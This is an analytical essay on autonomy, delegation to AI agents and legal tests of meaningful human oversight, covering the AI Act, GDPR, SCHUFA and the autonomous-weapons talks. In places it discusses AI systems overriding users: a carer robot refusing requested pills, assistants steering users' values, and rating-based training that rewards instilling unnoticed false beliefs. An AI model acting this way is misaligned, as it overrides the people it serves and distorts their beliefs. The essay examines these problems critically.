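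Suppose a carer robot fetches things for an old man who can hardly walk. One night he asks for his sleeping pills, and the robot refuses because its supplier programmed it to keep them locked away after ten. Dworkin discusses a similar case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and is unsure whether she limits his liberty or autonomy. There is less doubt that the robot limits the old man's, because the husband could look for pills elsewhere, while the old man can get only what the robot brings him at that hour.

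Whether the robot is justified in refusing the man another pill depends partly on what he knows. Mill imagined someone about to cross a damaged bridge when there is no time to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him even then. Joel Feinberg defended the soft version, which permits intervention when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily but requires respect for a voluntary choice. On Feinberg's view, the robot may delay long enough to tell the man that he already took a pill at nine, and to call someone if he seems confused. If he understands and still wants another, keeping the box locked would be hard paternalism.

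Dworkin also distinguishes interfering with a person's means from interfering with her ends. If the man only wants to sleep and a second pill would keep him awake with nausea, refusing him the pill serves his end. If he asks for whisky because he cares more about enjoying the evening than about his liver, refusing him the whisky replaces his end with someone else's. Suppliers who say their products serve the user's goals are in effect promising never to do this. If the man himself had asked the robot to lock up the pills at ten, the refusal would not be paternalistic, because he consented to it in advance.

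### Can help that overrules nobody reduce autonomy?

A correspondence agent that never refuses its owner anything may still reduce her autonomy. People seldom have a complete set of goals, and they often find out what they want by having to choose. When an old friend invites her to visit, the owner has to decide whether she still cares about the friendship. If the agent predicts her answer and sends it, she gets the same result without having made up her mind. Mill thought that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, even if another way would be better in itself. By that standard, letting the agent choose for her could make her life less her own, even if it achieves all her goals.

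Delegating a decision can itself be an autonomous choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* explains that someone who claims authority over part of her life regards any power over it as illegitimate unless she authorises it. She can therefore authorise an agent, just as she can hire an accountant. A person who made every small decision herself would have little time for the large ones. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) likewise hold in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of conversations with Claude, that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself.

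The reply is convincing about the authorisation. But Mill also opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. An owner who wants to stay autonomous must therefore be able to take back what she delegates, and must know roughly what she has delegated. The reply also fails for acts that are worth doing only if the person does them herself.

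A navigation app is the easiest case for the reply. The driver chooses the destination, the app chooses the turns, and choosing between routes rarely teaches people what they value. She may lose the skill of finding her way, but Sharma and colleagues don't count a lost skill as disempowerment unless people need it to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Their example is forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. The loss may still matter a little under Prunkl's category of agency, since a hiker with a dead phone who can't read a map has few options. A larger problem arises if the driver asks for a good place to eat and the app sends her to whichever restaurant has paid for the listing, because she didn't authorise it to let someone else's payment decide where she eats.

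The carer robot is harder to judge because the man often values doing its tasks himself. It can dress him in two minutes, but he needs twenty to dress himself. If he asks for help because he would rather spend his energy in the garden, he has decided how to use his morning. If the robot starts doing up his buttons because a schedule requires him to be ready by nine, he ends up dressed, as he wanted, but nobody has asked whether he wanted to dress himself. If his children change the schedule through an app without telling him, they are treating him as someone to be managed, which relational accounts would count as a loss of autonomy even if he likes the new schedule.

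The effect of delegating a message depends on who receives it. A user loses nothing if her agent writes to the plumber. If it writes an apology to her sister, the letter is poor evidence that she is sorry, even if she read and approved every word. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". They had delegated freely, but the messages didn't express what they would have wanted to say. Someone writing in a second language might have the opposite experience, because the draft lets her say what she already had in mind. An assistant could help both kinds of user by asking what they want to say before offering any wording.

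### When to act, ask or stay silent

A system's questions take up the user's time and attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed a rule for deciding when a question is worth asking. Its example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that she would want to make an appointment. It then filled in her calendar, asked whether she wanted it to, or did nothing.

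The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. Suppose the owner's agent can accept an invitation for her, and p is the probability that she wants it to. Accepting is worth +10 if she does and −30 if she doesn't. Asking first is worth +8 or −2, because the interruption costs her 2 points either way, and silence is worth 0. (Horvitz used a scale from zero to one, and these figures are invented.) The expected values are:

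- Acting: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30
- Asking: 8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2
- Silence: 0

Asking is better than silence if 10p − 2 > 0, or p > 0.2. Acting is better than asking if 40p − 30 > 10p − 2, or p > 28/30 (about 0.93). Between these two thresholds, the agent should ask.

Now suppose she is preparing for a difficult meeting, and an interruption subtracts 5 points instead of 2. Asking is then worth +5 or −5, which averages 10p − 5. The threshold for asking rises to 0.5, and the threshold for acting falls to 25/30, or about 0.83.

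| Chance that she wants help | Acting | Asking, if an interruption costs 2 | Asking, if it costs 5 | Best choice at a cost of 2 | Best choice at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −26 | −1 | −4 | Silence | Silence |
| 0.40 | −14 | 2 | −1 | Ask | Silence |
| 0.70 | −2 | 5 | 2 | Ask | Ask |
| 0.90 | 6 | 7 | 4 | Ask | Act |
| 0.95 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.5 | Act | Act |

When the penalty for interrupting is larger, the agent stays silent more often, but it also acts without asking more often. If the probability that the owner wants to accept the invitation is 0.9, the agent would ask her on a quiet afternoon but accept without asking before the meeting, and one time in ten she wouldn't want it to. If the penalty were more than 7.5 points, the agent would never ask. If there were no penalty, the thresholds would be 0 and 1 and the agent would always ask, as the robot does in the basic off-switch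 game when the person judges correctly.

It seems wrong for an agent to act more freely on someone's behalf because she is busy, especially since she is then less likely to notice a mistake. Horvitz's framework can partly correct for this, because an unwanted action also does more harm when she is concentrating on something else. If a wrongly accepted invitation did her 60 points of harm instead of 30, the threshold for acting would rise back to about 0.92.

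LookOut had other safeguards. It waited until the user had probably finished reading, allowing more time for longer messages, and it treated silence as a no, withdrawing its question if the user didn't answer. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week instead of guessing. Users could also set the values or the thresholds themselves. This probably did the most for their autonomy, because someone who always wanted to be asked could set LookOut to do that.

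### What the rule leaves out

In these figures, an invitation the agent accepts counts as a complete success if the owner wanted to go. But she may care about answering her friends herself. If she loses more than 2 points when the agent answers for her, even correctly, then acting is worth less than asking even if the agent is certain she wants to go. So the rule can account for the value of deciding for oneself if someone supplies a number, but the agent can't find that number in her email. Kantians would also object to using any number, because they think people must respect another adult's right to decide, however much good they could do by ignoring it.

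The rule also takes a person's preferences as fixed. LookOut kept learning from what its users did. If the owner starts agreeing to her agent's suggestions because agreeing is easiest, the agent's estimate of p goes up, and eventually it stops asking. Its predictions have become more accurate, but partly because she has adapted to them. Jon Elster called this adaptive preference formation, as when the fox who can't reach the grapes decides that it doesn't want them. Adomavicius and colleagues (2013) found a related effect in an experiment, where an algorithm's recommendations influenced how highly people rated videos.

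Such a change is not necessarily a loss, since friends also influence people's tastes. Christman's question of whether she would reject the new preference if she saw how she had acquired it is more useful here than the rule. An agent could give her a chance to find out by sometimes asking an open question without a suggestion, even when it can predict her answer with high confidence.

### Testing assistants with simulated users

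*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measures how far 25 language models support human agency, defined there as a person's capacity to shape her future deliberately by acting. It tests six behaviours with 500 messages each. One language model wrote the messages, posing as a user, and another, OpenAI's o3, graded the replies by deducting points from ten.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
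|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money or similar benefits | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Deferring important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision for her | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | Asks for guidance without being told the answer | 33.5% |
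| Maintaining social boundaries | Proposes a relationship, such as romantic partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer was best at everything. Anthropic's models had the highest scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1 per cent, meaning they often steered users with unusual values back towards conventional benefits. Newer models were much better at asking clarifying questions. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62 and 81 per cent, whereas 12 older models scored under 10. But Anthropic's scores on social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent for its Claude 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent for Claude 4. The newest models tested date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

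Some of the scores also depend on disputed views about autonomy. The benchmark rewards a clarifying question whenever crucial information is missing, but by Horvitz's rule guessing is sometimes better, and Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may prefer it. The test of important decisions is more doubtful. The simulated user asks the model to decide and explains why, for instance because she is under stress. The typical model hesitated and then made a recommendation, which someone who sees delegation as an exercise of autonomy could reasonably prefer to a refusal.

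People don't agree about these matters either. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 crowdworkers grade 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a single worker's scores agreed with the average of the others at 0.32, while o3's agreed with the workers' average at 0.58. o3 is therefore a fair substitute for a panel of crowdworkers, although the workers disagree among themselves. Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the benchmark to rank models or as a training target. All the tests were single messages in English, so they could not detect an assistant that changes what someone wants over several months.

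### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

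A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a second graded the rest from "none" to "severe". For example, an assistant that confirms a user's belief in a government plot against her has severe potential to distort her view of reality. Severe potential for this kind of distortion was the most common, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in at least 1 in 10,000 conversations.

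The rates depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of use. This difference fits the comparison between the apology and the plumber, since personal conversations involve far more choices that express someone's values.

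"Potential" is a broad category, however. A user who hands many decisions to Claude counts as having severe potential for distorted action, even if she has thought about the arrangement and is happy with it. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs of actual harm. They found that 0.048 per cent of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and 0.018 per cent signs that she had acted against her values, such as regret over a message she had sent. They found no cases of distorted value judgements.

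Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as a probable lower bound, because many people who regret following advice never come back to say so. But grading errors could also have made the figures too high. If the graders wrongly flagged only 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, they would produce about as many cases of distorted belief as the study found. In validation tests, the main grader was within one severity level of human ratings more than 95 per cent of the time. That is good enough for comparing subjects, but not for settling rates this low. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their numbers as exact.

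A second set of more than 500,000 conversations came from users who clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, although this may be because different people were giving feedback or users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Training an assistant on such ratings alone would therefore discourage it from contributing to actions that users regret, but would reward it for contributing to false beliefs that they don't notice.

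## Legal tests of human control

Suppose a clerk in a benefits office confirms 300 decisions a day that a program has prepared. If she works seven and a half hours without a break, she has 90 seconds for each. Whether she or the program decides matters legally because people in many countries have rights against automated decisions that they don't have against human ones. Depending on the law, the test may be whether she is present, is able to intervene, or has in fact influenced the result.

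### The AI Act and the power to intervene

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include programs that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for benefits. Most of the duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system, which must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, sets out what an overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

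- understand what the system can and cannot do
- monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it, for example with a stop button that brings it to a halt in a safe state

An inspector can check the last two items by trying the controls. Automation bias is harder to check, because a provider can warn the overseer about it without making her less prone to it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that the bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

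Article 14 therefore mainly requires that a person be able to intervene. The overseer does not have to approve each output, and a system can comply even if the overseer never changes a result.

The duties of deployers, the organisations that use these systems, are less clear. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But In Principle points out that no provision directly tells deployers to have the system overseen, and calls this an essential defect. Read literally, the Act might let a benefits office appoint qualified overseers and never have them oversee the system. In Principle rejects that reading because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which have to include oversight measures. This is a convincing account of what lawmakers wanted, but it gives the office little guidance if the provider has left those measures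 out.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a street camera's footage against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9 per cent of them. But two people who look at the same blurred picture of a lookalike will often make the same mistake. The two-person rule also does not apply to police, border, migration and asylum authorities, some of the most likely users, where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

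None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including benefits decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

### Influence on the result: Article 22 and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply, with safeguards, when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

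An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm whatever the program decides. European data protection authorities say in guidelines revised in 2018 that the decision is still solely automated if the employee routinely applies the program's results without any actual influence on them. The authorities also say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

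The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it had just produced a score and that the lender had made the decision.

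The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, the woman would have had no effective protection, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA could say it had made no decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

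The Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Frequent agreement between a loan officer's decisions and the scores suggests reliance, but a careful officer might reach the same decisions independently. A better test would be to change only the score in a sample of files and see whether the officer's decisions change too. If they nearly always do, she adds little judgment of her own, even if she spends ten minutes on each file.

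### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in United Kingdom law. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

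The consequences are milder than under the EU rule. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell the person and let her make representations, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as the medical records behind a disability claim.

Guidance on AI from the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, gives more detail, although it was first written before the 2025 Act. It says reviewers must be actively involved, weigh the system's recommendation alongside other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to override it. If a reviewer routinely agrees with the system and cannot show that she has genuinely assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated.

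This test puts the burden on the organisation to show that human reviewers influence decisions. The guidance suggests recording how often reviewers accept or reject the program's output, and why. Such records are useful but easy to manipulate. A manager worried about a low rejection rate could encourage staff to overturn a few harmless recommendations, which would improve the figures without helping anyone whose claim the program had wrongly refused.

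### Appropriate levels of judgment over weapons

Military rules have to cover machines that may act before anyone can review their choices. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, this requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control of it.

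A commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, the period and the type of target before launch. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a Lieber Institute article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani, reads the standard as also requiring that people be able to intervene and override the weapon. That reading goes beyond the phrase itself, and the directive treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon. But if a weapon cannot keep to the time and area its commander intended, the directive requires it to end the attack or seek further human input.

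American officials defend the word "appropriate" on the grounds that the right level of human control depends on the circumstances. A ship's defences against a swarm of drones may have to fire within seconds, whereas the operator of a drone circling over a city may have time for closer judgment. That is a good argument against one fixed level of control, but it does not settle who decides what is appropriate or how an outsider could show that the decision was wrong.

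Mako and Al-Thani accept that in a long war, a flexible standard can become oversight in name only. They cite Israel's Lavender system, whose operators reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each human target it proposed in Gaza. Israel's army has denied relying on a program to identify targets and says its analysts check them independently. If the reports are right, operators were present and could reject a target, but had less than a quarter of the time the benefits clerk has for each claim.

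### The Geneva text

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the text affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement.

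The adopted text does not seem to require anyone to be watching when the weapon attacks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before the system selects a target. Italy said that the adopted text recognises both direct and indirect control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said shortly before the adoption that the references to control should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase.

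Indirect control is possible in principle, as a standing instruction shows, but it depends on knowing beforehand what the machine will do. The deletions from the final text therefore matter. Human Rights Watch reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were removed after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. Norway regretted that the text also omitted a requirement for a person to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. The chair said that the remaining measures still rest on people's ability to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Even so, a commander who exercises control only before launch depends more on the weapon's reliability than a commander who can watch the weapon and stop it.

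### A treaty or more talks

The CCW's Review Conference was supposed to decide what to do with this text. It ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument, but no commitment to a treaty. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

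Most states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the conference open treaty negotiations, and that about 100 countries supported binding rules. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the conference's weaker result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

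The disagreement is partly about whether existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted more time to work out how existing rules apply. Austria responded to such arguments by saying that different national interpretations could undermine the law, and that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle what ten years of talks had left open.

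Singapore argued that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states most capable of building these weapons stayed outside it. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. More than 160 states joined it without the United States, Russia or China, but in 2025 several of Russia's neighbours decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people, whatever human control is claimed over them. The rules would also limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates this limit with a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops. The bus may be a lawful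 target when the commander launches the weapon but a protected civilian object again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time, so the commander's judgement is more likely to still hold.

### Green's objection to requiring oversight

Ben Green thinks many rules of this kind make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight of such programs. He argued that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies expect, partly because of automation bias, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a program with known flaws because a person will check its results, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

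A Polish programme for unemployed people fits this argument. From 2014, a computer sorted them into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil liberties group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong. But the authorities could describe the system as advisory even though clerks almost always kept its result.

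One reply is that people oversee some systems well, so a general prohibition would give up useful protection. Green's own proposal allows for this by requiring an agency, before it deploys a program, to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. A benefits office could include files with known errors in a trial and count how many the clerks correct. If they corrected few, the office could not cite their oversight as a reason to approve the program.

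But an agency that wants the program may design an easy trial. Green therefore wants institutions to oversee the agency, with public review and democratic approval of its justification. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) similarly argues for building distrust of the overseers into oversight arrangements, for example through collective decisions, limited terms of office and the option of going to court.

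Institutions can find patterns that no clerk would see, such as a program that refuses too many people with irregular working hours. They are less help to someone wrongly refused money for this month's rent, because a review may take a year. An institution may also have the power to suspend a program but never use it, like the official who would never halt the benefits system. That power therefore needs testing too, and claimants still need a person who can correct their case quickly.

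### The clerk's 300 decisions

Suppose the clerk is trained, can open the whole file, and can override any recommendation. She changes 1 in 1,000 recommendations, or about one every three working days. The weapons rules don't apply to her, but applying their standards by analogy is instructive.

| Test | What it requires of a person | Probable result for the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | The provider may well pass, but 90 seconds per case casts doubt on the office's support for her |
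| GDPR, Article 22 | Actual influence on the decision | Fails if she routinely confirms the results |
| SCHUFA judgment | That others do not rely strongly on an automated score | If an outside agency supplies the score, producing it may itself be the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | Probably fails unless the office can show that she assesses the cases |
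| US directive, by analogy | A system that allows appropriate judgement | Could pass on the strength of her managers' choices |
| Geneva text, by analogy | Human control and judgement, direct or indirect | Could pass if her managers set and understand the program's limits |
| Green's proposal | Evidence, before deployment, that oversight works | Fails until someone has tested it |

Sitting at the desk is not enough to satisfy any of these tests. But the laws that require only an ability to intervene are easier for the office to meet, because it can show an inspector that she has an override button.

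Her rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't show whether she has real influence. If the program makes one mistake in every 1,000 recommendations and she always finds it, she is an excellent overseer. If it makes 20, she finds at most one in 20. The office could distinguish these cases by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones, while making sure that no planted one reaches a claimant. It would have good evidence of her influence if she corrected 80 out of 100, but not if she corrected only five.

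Failing the GDPR or British test would not necessarily make the program unlawful. National law can authorise automated benefit decisions, in which case claimants would be entitled to safeguards. The office might even improve its oversight by letting the program grant the 280 clearest claims alone. The clerk could then spend more than 22 minutes on each of the 20 most doubtful claims, including every proposed refusal. But the office would legally have to treat 280 decisions a day as automated, where before it could claim that a person had made all 300. An office that wanted to avoid this would have a reason to keep her confirming all 300 claims at 90 seconds each.
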